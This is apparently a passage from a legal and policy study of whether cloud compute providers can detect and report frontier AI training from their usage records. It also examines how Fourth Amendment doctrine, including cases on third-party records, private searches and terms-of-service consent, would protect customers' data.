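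Rahman and Tajdari's figures depend on the mix of jobs in the same way. When their program labeled a job as training, it was right 97.4 percent of the time, but about six in ten of the jobs they ran were training. With the same error rates and only 100 targets among 100,000 jobs, such a label would be right about 3 percent of the time. Heim and colleagues were concerned with this kind of problem when they wrote that even a 5 percent error rate might be prohibitively high, given what a mistaken report to a regulator could mean for a customer.

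A provider can reduce false alarms more effectively by analyzing fewer jobs than by improving the classifier. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, about half the alarms would still be wrong. But billing records show which customers have enough chips to reach the threshold, and very few do. Suppose this check removes all but 500 of the 100,000 jobs and keeps all 100 reportable ones. The original classifier would then flag 103 jobs, 95 of them correctly. The provider would need to check only the size of the other 99,500 jobs, which would also better protect the privacy of the customers who ran them.

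Heim and colleagues propose a process of this kind. The provider would list the hardware configurations big enough for frontier training and ask customers who want one to declare how they intend to use it. It would compare the declaration with an automated classification and follow up where the result was uncertain. A customer flagged by mistake could then answer the provider's questions before anyone contacted the government.

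### What the records leave out

Usage data shows how much computing a customer does and sometimes what type, but not what a model is for or whether it can do anything dangerous. Suppose two customers in the same data center each rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days. One is a start-up training a model to handle insurance claims, and the other is training a model to find flaws in other people's software. Their invoices would be identical, and their power use and network traffic could be too.

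Size is a weak substitute for that knowledge, since developers can change a model's abilities with very little compute. The Joint Research Centre study gives the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. A late stage of its training, which taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. This stage raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but according to the study, similar techniques can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for safety. The start-up's cluster could do the computation for this stage in about two minutes, and nobody would notice it in a quarterly total.

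European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once it has passed 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can try to show that the model's actual capabilities do not pose one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That evidence has to come from tests that the developer can run but the provider can't. The threshold also goes out of date. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. A determined customer can also evade a threshold, so a record of computing below it does not prove compliance.

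### Encryption and the provider's view

To learn more, a provider would have to look at the start-up's code, data or model. Customers can encrypt their files in storage and on the network, and if only the customer holds the keys, the provider has only scrambled data. But the machine normally has to decrypt the files in its memory before it can train on them, and the provider controls the software that manages the machine. During training, the customer therefore depends largely on the provider's rules. According to Heim and colleagues, providers will not access customer data without permission unless they need to keep a cluster healthy or the law compels them, and they typically audit their employees' access.

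Confidential computing is meant to use hardware to keep a provider from reading a customer's data while it is being processed. The chip runs the customer's program inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the provider's administrators and management software cannot read. The chip encrypts any data that leaves that area. The customer can withhold its keys until the chip has proved which hardware and software are in use, a step called remote attestation. Nvidia's H100 and many recent data-center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and cloud companies increasingly offer it.

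If the start-up uses confidential computing and keeps its own keys, the provider cannot read the 17 trillion tokens or the finished weights while the protection holds. An official who ordered the provider to hand them over would get encrypted data. Customers want this protection mainly because it also stops a curious employee, or a hacker who has broken into the provider's systems, from reading their data.

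When a customer's work is encrypted, the provider can still count the chips and hours, measure the power entering the building, and see how much data moves across its network. Whether it can also read measurements from inside a protected chip depends on how the hardware is set up. The provider can therefore still estimate the FLOP used, and it has at least some of the evidence needed to tell training from inference. Confidential computing may eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about its work, such as which safety test it ran, without disclosing anything else, but Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had fully validated this in commercial use.

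### Which duties the records can satisfy

A provider's existing records are enough to meet duties that depend on the amount of computing. The November 2026 remote-access rule is among the easiest to apply because its limit depends on the peak speed of the chips a customer can use, not how heavily the customer uses them. Applying a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP requires the estimate above, which will show whether most customers exceed the threshold but leave some near it in doubt. The chip model and rental dates, also required under the January 2024 draft, are on the invoice. Providers can also use account records to meet duties to identify customers, but they must look beyond their own files if they have to trace a customer's owners.

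If the law requires a provider to report training, rather than heavy use in general, the provider must also classify what its customers are running. It can combine telemetry with the customer's declaration, but it will make mistakes, and the studies do not yet show how many it would make on a live cluster of 10,000 chips. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring a report on every rental above a certain size, but the government would then receive records on customers who train nothing, such as a company that rents 10,000 chips to run a popular chatbot.

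Some duties require information that the provider's records don't contain. They include the 2024 draft's test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 that cluster operators assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The recommender exemption in the November rule raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree. To meet these duties, a provider must either ask the customer or inspect the customer's content. If the customer uses confidential computing and holds its own keys, the provider can't inspect the content without the customer's cooperation and has to rely on what the customer tells it or chooses to prove.

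## Whether customers keep a right to privacy in records a provider holds

By the end of its rental, the start-up will have left identity data, usage data and content on the provider's systems. If a federal agency asks the provider for some of this, the start-up can object under the Fourth Amendment only if the agency is "searching" something in which the start-up has a right to privacy. Otherwise, the start-up's own Fourth Amendment rights do not require officials to have a warrant or any suspicion. Courts have not yet decided whether customers who train AI in the cloud have a right to privacy in these records, so lawyers argue from cases about phone booths, bank checks, email and cell phone location.

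### The test for a search and the third-party doctrine

Early American courts asked whether officials had physically intruded on private property. The Supreme Court looked beyond physical intrusion in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after federal agents recorded a man's conversations in a phone booth without going inside. The Court treated the recording as a search because the caller could expect his conversation to stay private. Judges have since used a two-part test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

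Most cloud customers can easily meet the first requirement because, as *Compute Monitoring* points out, courts treat passwords and encryption as evidence that someone expects privacy. No formula determines which expectations count as reasonable. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court majority referred only to "guideposts", such as the Amendment's aims of securing the "privacies of life" against arbitrary power and hindering pervasive police surveillance.

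Nine years after *Katz*, the Court placed a large class of records outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the canceled checks and deposit slips the government had obtained from his bank. He had given the information to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialed on his landline, since he had conveyed them to the phone company to make his calls.

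This is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to a business. Taken literally, it would leave the start-up's training data with almost no protection, because the data is stored on the provider's machines much as a check is kept in a bank's files. But in *Smith* the Court distinguished the numbers dialed from the contents of the calls, which *Katz* protects. Much of the later law depends on whether a digital record is more like a dialed number or a conversation.

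### Email and cell-site records

The first important digital case was a fraud prosecution over an herbal supplement. Investigators compelled an internet company to hand over 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant or notice to him, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010). In *United States v. Warshak*, Judge Boggs (2010) held for the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals that Warshak had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the emails even though the company stored them. The bank in *Miller* had used its customer's papers in its own business, whereas an email company only carries and stores messages meant for someone else. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states.

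The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine by five votes to four in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) (ZwillGen, *Summary of Supreme Court's Decision in Carpenter v. United States*, 2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to produce a week of Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, which show which cell towers a phone has connected to and so roughly where it was. The Court protected these records partly because they reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers do, since a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. It also reasoned that people don't share the records in any ordinary sense, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. The justices called the decision narrow and left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

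### *Chatrie v. United States*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Surveillance footage seemed to show him talking on a cell phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones near the scene. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous data on the 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of these users and received two hours of location data for each, including movements beyond the 150-meter radius. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

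On June 29, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that police could pick any two hours they liked from a database covering everyone, and that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. But Google had repeatedly urged its users to do so, and had warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Kagan added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email and uploading photos, requires some kind of opt-in, and that people do not give up their privacy by doing such ordinary things.

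For cloud customers, the most useful part of the opinion is its discussion of whom the data belonged to. Wireless carriers keep cell-site records for their own purposes, and most customers don't know the records exist, but users of Location History consult it and can edit it. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. A customer's training data fits that description much better than an invoice for chip-hours does.

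Gorsuch would abandon the *Katz* test and ask whether officials had searched someone's "papers" or "effects". He reads "effects" to include almost any personal property. Google's terms let Chatrie review, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorized access. Gorsuch thought this gave Chatrie most of an owner's rights. He added that Virginia's Computer Crimes Act classes computer data as property, and that people who hand their keys to a valet still own them. The legal term for such an arrangement is bailment, as Harper notes in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* (2026). Matthew Tokson objects in *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that no authority establishes that location data is property. The objection has less force for model weights, which a company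 can license or sell.

Justice Alito, in dissent, would have applied *Miller*. He reasoned that Chatrie gave Google his location, which Google used for advertising among other things, and took the risk that Google would disclose it. Alito also criticized the majority's distinction between location data and bank records, arguing that card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a gift to a church as clearly as a phone can. He thought the third-party doctrine still covers Amazon purchases and Google searches, but feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually lead courts to require warrants for them. Justice Barrett agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have taken the case.

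The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. A valid warrant needs probable cause and must describe the search with particularity. This one included very little about how officers would choose which users to examine more closely. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held at least the later steps of the search unconstitutional for that reason.

Even a clear right may not help customers much. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, stresses that the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and that outside criminal investigations the Court has approved administrative warrants without the usual probable cause. Courts may also admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police relied on a warrant in good faith. Carpenter's conviction stood despite his victory, and Chatrie's probably will too. Even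 when police need a warrant, a judge's review can be quick. One study that Daniel Solove quotes on the TeachPrivacy blog (2026) found that judges eventually approve 98 percent of applications and take a median of three minutes to review one.

### How much of the doctrine is left

Legal commentators disagree about how far *Chatrie* goes. Tokson thinks it leaves the third-party doctrine "on life support", because people will no longer lose protection by taking part in common activities they could in theory avoid. He expects this protection to cover much of what people do online. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says there is serious doubt that the doctrine still works for digital information. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* instead calls the decision a "modest and incremental" extension of *Carpenter*, and says the Court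 has never fully explained why bank records and dialed numbers should be different.

The law firm WilmerHale, which filed a brief supporting neither side, takes a middle position. Its paper *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) says that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less and less. The firm predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data that customers treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. This seems the safest basis for prediction, because it follows the majority's reasoning without assuming that the Court has overruled cases it took care to distinguish. Under this approach, courts would probably treat the different kinds of records a compute provider holds quite differently.

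### Identity data

The start-up has little chance of keeping its identity data private under the Fourth Amendment. Its name and bank details resemble the records in *Miller*, and the provider needs them to run the account. *Compute Monitoring* reports that several appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address because it does not disclose what they said or read.

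*Chatrie* weakens one argument for that result. In *United States v. Soybel* (2021), the Seventh Circuit distinguished IP data from cell-site records partly because internet users must act to create IP data, while a phone connects to towers whenever it is on. The Supreme Court has now refused to make protection depend on that difference, at least for phones.

A long record of logins is a harder case than a single IP address. An IP address can show roughly where someone connected, and Location History used IP addresses as one of its sources. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required login records from which officials might work out when an engineer traveled or which nights she worked from home. She could argue that these records amount to a log of her movements. The start-up could not make that claim for her, because people can assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights.

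### Content

At the other extreme, the start-up's code, training data and model weights have the best claim to protection. They resemble the documents on Kagan's list because the start-up made or gathered them, works with them, and decides who may see them. Gorsuch's approach supports the same conclusion, since cloud contracts typically leave customers in control of their content. Six justices wrote or joined opinions whose reasoning would help the start-up.

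Constitutional protection for stored content is still a prediction, because the holding in *Chatrie* concerns location data. A federal statute already requires a warrant for stored content, as WilmerHale notes. A constitutional rule would still matter because Congress could change the statute. Some courts have allowed a provider's terms of service to reduce a customer's privacy.

If the start-up later runs its model as a chatbot, the provider's machines will also hold users' prompts, and each user would have a separate privacy claim. A prompt can resemble a private letter, which would support protecting it under *Warshak*, but it can also resemble a search query, and Alito placed search histories under the third-party doctrine. The majority did not say how it would treat search queries or prompts.

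### Whether encryption adds protection

In *Compute Monitoring*, written in 2025, before *Chatrie*, Lisa Lu bases her argument about content largely on encryption. Courts have found that people can reasonably expect privacy in a locked briefcase because the owner has taken steps to conceal its contents, and Lu compares encryption to the lock. One federal trial court has likened encrypted files to objects in opaque containers. Another counted a password and encryption in favor of a laptop owner's expectation of privacy, although it upheld the search on other grounds. Lu also thinks customers who encrypt their data may have a stronger claim than phone users, because the customers made a deliberate choice, while phone location records accumulate without the user doing anything.

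Confidential computing strengthens this argument. The Court reasoned in *Miller* that the depositor had exposed his checks to the bank's employees. When the provider's employees cannot read the start-up's data, it is hard to say that the start-up has revealed anything to a third party.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, took the opposite view in a 2001 article, arguing that encryption makes a message harder to understand but can't create a right to privacy in it. He compared encryption to writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. If officers lawfully have a letter in a language they don't know, they may find someone to translate it.

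Lu collects several replies to Kerr. Candice Gliksberg argues that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because nobody can guess a modern encryption key, which at most two people share, while anyone can learn a language or work out a simple cipher. Stephen Henderson points out that courts upheld the searches in Kerr's examples for other reasons, such as that the owners had abandoned the items. David Couillard adds that encryption may be the only lock available for data on someone else's computer. Lu also argues that the Supreme Court has treated digital data as different in kind since Kerr wrote, for instance by requiring a warrant in *Riley v. California* (2014) to search the phone of someone under arrest.

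The replies show that encryption is more than translation, but they don't fully answer Kerr, who objects to treating encryption as the source of the right to privacy. A customer may have that right in a document for another reason, as in *Chatrie*. Google could read Chatrie's Location History, and the Court protected it anyway because he could reasonably see it as his own. Lu's conclusion about content is therefore stronger than when she wrote it, and it depends less on encryption. Kerr's argument would matter most in a situation *Chatrie* does not address, where officials already lawfully had an encrypted copy of the weights and later found a way to read it.

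### Detailed usage logs

Lu accepted that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage data, because providers rely on it for routine business, as the phone company in *Smith* relied on dialed numbers. This still looks right for the basic invoice after *Chatrie*. The provider couldn't have supplied the start-up's chips or billed for them without recording the order. The closest comparison in the opinions is an Amazon purchase history. Even Alito, who feared the decision's reach, thought the decision left such a history unprotected.

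A detailed log of what the chips were doing is harder to classify, because it resembles a location record in several ways. The chips produce the readings automatically, without anyone at the start-up deciding to send them. The log covers every customer, so officials could look back at the past activity of anyone who later interested them, a feature that troubled the Court in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The fact that the provider created the log for its own use may not matter, since wireless carriers did the same with cell-site records. The log may also reveal more than the customer expects, because network traffic can give clues to a model's size and design.

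Solove draws three possible limits on the third-party doctrine from *Chatrie*. The doctrine may not apply if the data is an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life, if producing it is an indispensable part of daily life, or if people view it as their own. Detailed usage logs fit all three conditions poorly.

The provider's chip records are certainly exhaustive. Monitoring software that takes nine measurements a second produces 777,600 readings a day from each chip, compared with about 720 a day for Location History. But the location readings mattered to the Court because they could show that someone had visited a clinic or a political rally, while a chip's temperature shows only how hard a machine is working. Renting chips may be indispensable to a start-up that can't afford its own, but it isn't an ordinary activity like the things people do with their phones. The start-up also can't edit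 or delete the provider's power readings, which weakens its claim that they belong to it and would probably defeat that claim under Gorsuch's approach.

None of this is certain, partly because the Court's distinctions are open to question. Solove points out that telephones and bank accounts were indispensable when the Court decided *Smith* and *Miller*, so indispensability can't explain why those cases survive. A court that took Tokson's broad view might decide that renting computers is a normal part of running a technology business and that customers shouldn't lose any privacy by doing it. Under present law, though, detailed usage logs seem closer to dialed numbers than to location records, because the logs are mainly about machines and the decisions protecting location data are about people's lives.

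Lawyers for the start-up might argue that the logs become private when officials collect enough of them. This is the "mosaic theory", which Lawfare describes as the idea that data aggregated over time can create a much more detailed and invasive picture. One power reading reveals almost nothing about the start-up's project, but 90 days of them might show how the work progressed. *Chatrie* makes this harder to argue, because Kagan rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". Obtaining even five minutes of chip readings would be a search if they were a protected kind of information. If they were not, the start-up might have no grounds to object to an official taking all 90 days. Tokson criticizes this part of the opinion because he thinks duration should matter in some cases, such as when photographing a house from the sidewalk is plainly lawful but filming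 it for months may not be.

### What officials can infer from the readings

The agency might ask only whether the start-up was training a model, without requesting the logs themselves. The provider could answer by running a classifier on its power readings. The obvious precedent is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which officers used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. The Court held that this was a search, even though the device showed nothing intimate, and the majority in *Chatrie* relied on the case. Power readings from a data center also let people infer activity inside that they cannot see.

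But in *Kyllo*, the Court was protecting a home, and the officers took the measurement themselves. A compute provider owns the building and the chips, and it already measures their power use to keep them running. *Kyllo* is a closer comparison when a customer uses confidential computing and the provider runs a classifier on power or traffic data to learn what the hardware was meant to hide. A court might then see the classifier as a way around the customer's precautions, though no court has yet ruled that it is.

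The label "training" should get the same protection as the underlying readings, even though the agency would receive only a one-word answer and no raw data. Alito stressed that Google gave the police a spreadsheet of facts computed from the Location History files, not the files themselves, and he thought Chatrie did not own those facts, but the majority still found a search. Present law probably gives the readings little protection. The start-up's position would be much stronger if the provider had to open the start-up's code to produce the label, or if a law forced the provider to look for something it otherwise would not.

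### Companies and foreign customers

Nearly all customers who rent chips on this scale are companies. Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that they cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. Much of the reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* applies poorly to companies because it concerns what location records reveal about a person's private life, such as visits to a doctor or a place of worship. *Warshak* does not establish equal protection for companies either, because its privacy holding concerned Steven Warshak's own emails, even though a company was also a defendant.

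This further weakens the already weak privacy claim in usage data. The start-up would mostly be trying to protect trade secrets, which are valuable but not what the Court means by the "privacies of life." A student who rents a few chips for a personal project could argue more convincingly that the log reveals her habits, although a reporting scheme with a high compute threshold would rarely cover her.

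Corporate status should matter less for content. Businesses also keep confidential documents, and a start-up's training data may include other people's medical or financial records. Exposing those records would harm the people they describe, even though the start-up cannot assert their rights. Gorsuch's approach may suit companies better than the majority's, because a company can own data just as a person can, and one of the historical sources he cites includes "commercial items and goods" among effects. But no other justice joined his opinion.

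Foreign customers, whom most American proposals single out, may have the weakest claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. He lacked the voluntary ties to the United States that would have brought him under the amendment's protection. If the start-up were French, it would still have its weights on a server in Virginia and a contract with an American company. *Verdugo-Urquidez* concerned property abroad and does not settle whether those connections would be enough.

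## When a monitoring duty makes the provider a government searcher

The start-up's code, training data and weights have a good claim to Fourth Amendment protection, but only against the government. If the provider opens these files for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, it can give the evidence to the police. But if a law orders the provider to look, the search may count as a government search.

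### What officials may do after a private search

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), unrelated to the 1976 bank-records case of the same name, draws the private search doctrine from two Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder inside a tube, put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again without a warrant. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the employees, and that the agent could repeat their search because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would learn nothing more. He also tested the powder, which went beyond their search, but the Court allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

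In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received someone else's films by mistake, read the explicit labels on the boxes and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films without a warrant. The Court found a violation because, before the viewing, one could only guess from the labels what the films showed. Officials may repeat a private search, but they need separate legal authority to go further.

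### The tests for a government agent

The Supreme Court has not given a single test for when a private searcher becomes a government agent, and the federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, have developed their own. *Compute Monitoring* sorts these tests into three groups. Two hypothetical laws illustrate their effect. A reporting law would require a provider to tell an agency if it learns that a customer is training a dangerous model. A scanning law would require the provider to search customers' jobs, including their code and data, for dangerous training.

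| Courts | What they consider | Reporting law | Scanning law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Whether the government knew of the search and went along with it; whether the searcher meant to help the government or serve its own ends | Probably private, if the provider learned the facts in the course of its own business | Probably governmental, since the provider searches in order to comply |
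| First Circuit | The government's part in starting the search; its intent and control; the searcher's main aim | Probably private, since officials had no part in the search | Probably governmental, especially if an agency chooses the classifier |
| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Whether the searcher performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated closely with officials; any one is enough | Probably private, since the law compels only the report | Governmental, since the law compels the search itself |

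Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a provider would not perform a public function merely by looking for crimes. A public function is one that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, but shopkeepers have long investigated theft and insurers have long investigated arson.

Compulsion is the main problem for a scanning law. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal regulations required railroads to test employees for drugs and alcohol after certain accidents. The Supreme Court treated these tests as government searches. It also treated tests that the regulations only permitted as government searches, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The regulations overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, gave the government a right to the results, barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test, and forbade employees to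 refuse. A law that allowed providers to inspect training runs on similar terms might have the same effect as one that required them to.

A search by a government agent can still be lawful. The Court went on to uphold the railroad tests as reasonable, even without warrants. But the government would have to justify such a search under the Fourth Amendment, which it doesn't have to do for a private search.

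### Why platforms may scan for abuse images

Courts have worked out most of this law in cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms that know of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. The same statute says platforms need not search for it, but many do. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

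Google's employees look at an illegal image once and record its hash value, a string of characters calculated from the file that serves as its fingerprint. Software then compares the hash values of customers' files with those on record. Google found two images attached to an email from William Miller's account this way. Miller argued that the legal duty to report such images had made Google a government agent. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because he was complaining about the scan and the law required only the report. It noted that teachers and doctors must report child abuse but don't become officials by doing so. English common law once required everyone to raise the "hue and cry" about felonies they knew of, and the court thought it would be odd if that duty had made everyone a government actor.

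Courts also give weight to a platform's motives. A company has a commercial reason to remove abuse images, because customers might leave a service known for hosting them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose, though *Compute Monitoring* calls that statement "conclusory". In May 2026 the same court took a similar view of Dropbox, a file-storage service, in *United States v. Adam Blocker*. Although the national center had given Dropbox detection software in return for a promise to report what it found, the court thought that Dropbox's private motive made the search look private, but it decided the case on another ground. Judges do not always agree on when cooperation makes a company a government agent. In *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022), a Ninth Circuit case about Yahoo's searches of chat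 messages, Judge Graber dissented on that question alone.

Stanford CIS (2020), a center for internet law, expects that if Congress replaced voluntary scanning with a duty to scan everything, the scans would violate the Fourth Amendment and courts would probably exclude the evidence. Defendants whom prosecutors can now convict might then go free. Platforms' reports are therefore usable in court partly because the platforms are free not to search.

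### A reporting duty that encourages searching

*Compute Monitoring* concludes that the January 2024 draft rule would not have made providers government agents, because it applied to training they knew about and did not require them to look for other training. This argument is convincing for facts that appear on an invoice, but less convincing for the draft's test of a model's capabilities, which gave cautious providers a reason to inspect customers' work.

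Park (2025), in a *Columbia Law Review* note, sees this danger in the proposed Cooper Davis Act, which would require platforms to report drug crimes and would prohibit "deliberate blindness" to them. Although the bill is modeled on the law about abuse images, Park argues that it would encourage large-scale automated searches. Drug crimes also depend heavily on context, since a message about pills may come from a dealer or a pharmacist, whereas an abuse image is illegal in anyone's account.

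Whether training is dangerous depends at least as much on context. A model that finds flaws in software may belong to a criminal or to a company that repairs them. A provider would have to read much more than a fingerprint to tell the two apart. If a statute punished the provider for not trying, the start-up could argue from *Skinner* that the government had encouraged the search strongly enough to be responsible for it. A safer reporting law would state expressly, as the law on abuse images does, that providers have no duty to search.

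### Opening what a machine has flagged

Even if the provider's scan is a private search, an official may need a warrant to open the files it flags. Appeals courts disagree about whether a warrant is required when software has matched a file to a known image but no employee has looked at the customer's copy.

The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *Miller*, allow officers to open an exactly matching file without a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. It reasoned that a Google employee had already judged the same image and that the computer merely recognized it again. The court also distinguished hash values from the film labels in *Walter* because a program computes a hash value from the file's entire contents. According to one manual, the chance that two different files share a hash value is about one in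 9.2 quintillion.

The Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), require police to get a warrant before opening matched files that the provider has not opened. The Fourth Circuit did the same in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026). Google had matched 156 of Nico Lowers's files by hash value and opened 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three of the others. The court held that opening the files gave her more information than the match had, since a hash value does not describe a picture. It also held that an employee's earlier viewing of someone else's copy could not reduce Lowers's privacy in his own. The court required the government to prove that the software was reliable, and the government had offered no evidence of this.

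Lawyers often cite *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) on this side of the split, but its holding is narrower. AOL's software had matched one image in an email, and an analyst at the national center opened the whole email and all four attachments. Then-Judge Gorsuch wrote for the Tenth Circuit that this went beyond AOL's search. He left open how the court would have ruled if the analyst had opened only the matching image.

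A classifier that flags dangerous training would be harder to defend under the private search doctrine than any of these hash matches, because it predicts what a new job is rather than recognizing something a person has already examined. In *Walter*, people could similarly guess from the labels what was on the films. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that human review had come first and declined to say whether software alone could carry out a private search. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit considered a Google tool that also flags slightly altered videos. The court knew of no other court that had extended the doctrine to inexact matches, and it declined to do so.

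Classifier error makes the extension even harder. In the earlier invented example, only one flagged job in 22 was reportable, which is far from virtual certainty. An agency that received such a flag would probably need a warrant to open the start-up's code or weights, even in the Eleventh Circuit. It could read the flag itself more freely if the provider had produced it from billing and power records. A flag might help the agency get a warrant. The Second Circuit thought a hash match may well establish probable cause, but a judge would have reason to want more evidence when most of a classifier's flags are wrong.

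The provider could have an engineer inspect flagged jobs before reporting them, so that officials who then looked at the jobs would only be repeating her search. But the more closely she examined customers' work under a monitoring law, the harder it would be to show that she did it for the company's own purposes. *Online Service Providers and the Fight Against Child Exploitation* (Kosseff, 2021) describes platforms as walking a similarly fine and "sometimes untenable" line.

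A customer can win on the need for a warrant and still lose the case, as Carpenter did. The Fourth Circuit found an illegal search but upheld Lowers's conviction because the evidence against him had turned up months later through a series of other events. The D.C. Circuit assumed a violation but allowed the evidence because the detective had relied on a judge's statement that he needed no warrant.

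### Providers that promise not to look

Compute providers would find it harder than Google or Facebook to show a business reason for scanning content. *Compute Monitoring* reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and that Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors. Both sell confidential computing, which is meant to make it impossible for the provider to see customers' data. The note finds no public evidence that the leading providers examine the details of the models their customers train. If one of them began examining those details a month after Congress required it, a court could easily conclude that the law was the reason.

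The provider could reply that it has its own reasons to monitor. Amazon's and Google's rules for cloud customers prohibit illegal and harmful uses, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate violations. A provider might also sincerely fear damage to its reputation if a customer used its chips to build a tool for attacking hospitals. This argument would be fairly strong if the provider had been checking for such uses before the law took effect.

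However, a search can still count as the government's when a company has its own motive for it. Railroads had their own reasons to want sober crews, but the Supreme Court still attributed the tests in *Skinner* to the government. Kosseff notes that there is little case law on mixed motives, where some of the employees behind a search want to protect the business and others want to help the police.

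Monitoring usage data is easier to defend because providers already measure chip use, power and network traffic for billing, maintenance and security. A classifier that runs on those measurements departs less from their usual practice. If a provider had to get around a customer's encryption, it would be doing something its product is designed to prevent.

### Consent through terms of service

The government might argue that the start-up agreed to a search when it accepted the provider's terms. Voluntary consent removes the need for a warrant, even when the police do the searching.

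*Compute Monitoring* recounts that courts reached conflicting results well before 2026. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal trial court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented to a scan by accepting terms that let Microsoft access and disclose his files to enforce its rules. In *State v. Pauli*, a Minnesota appeals court held that a Dropbox user had lost any reasonable expectation of privacy by breaking terms that allowed the company to review his files. The state's supreme court later affirmed on other grounds.

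In *United States v. Irving* (2018), by contrast, a Kansas federal court found that a Facebook user kept his expectation of privacy. Facebook's terms said that he owned his content and did not expressly warn that the company would monitor accounts for crimes and report them. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York federal court held that terms of service do not end a user's expectation of privacy, but that they can establish consent if they make clear that the provider will actively help law enforcement, and that a passing reference to the police was not enough.

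The appeals courts are now divided as well. In *Blocker*, Dropbox's terms said it could examine files for illegal use and disclose them for certain purposes. Judge Easterbrook treated this as valid consent, although few customers read such terms. He considered it irrelevant that the terms said Dropbox "may" look rather than that it would, since someone who tells the police they may search a house has consented whether or not they search it.

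The Fourth Circuit instead compared a cloud customer to a hotel guest, who knows that housekeeping has a key but does not expect the police to search the room. Easterbrook argues in response to such decisions that a customer who gives one recipient permission to act can still keep everyone else out, so consent need not end all privacy.

In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights*, Orin Kerr (2024) argues that such contracts matter little, because private contracts define the relationship between the parties, whereas Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government. He applies this reasoning to both consent and the expectation of privacy.

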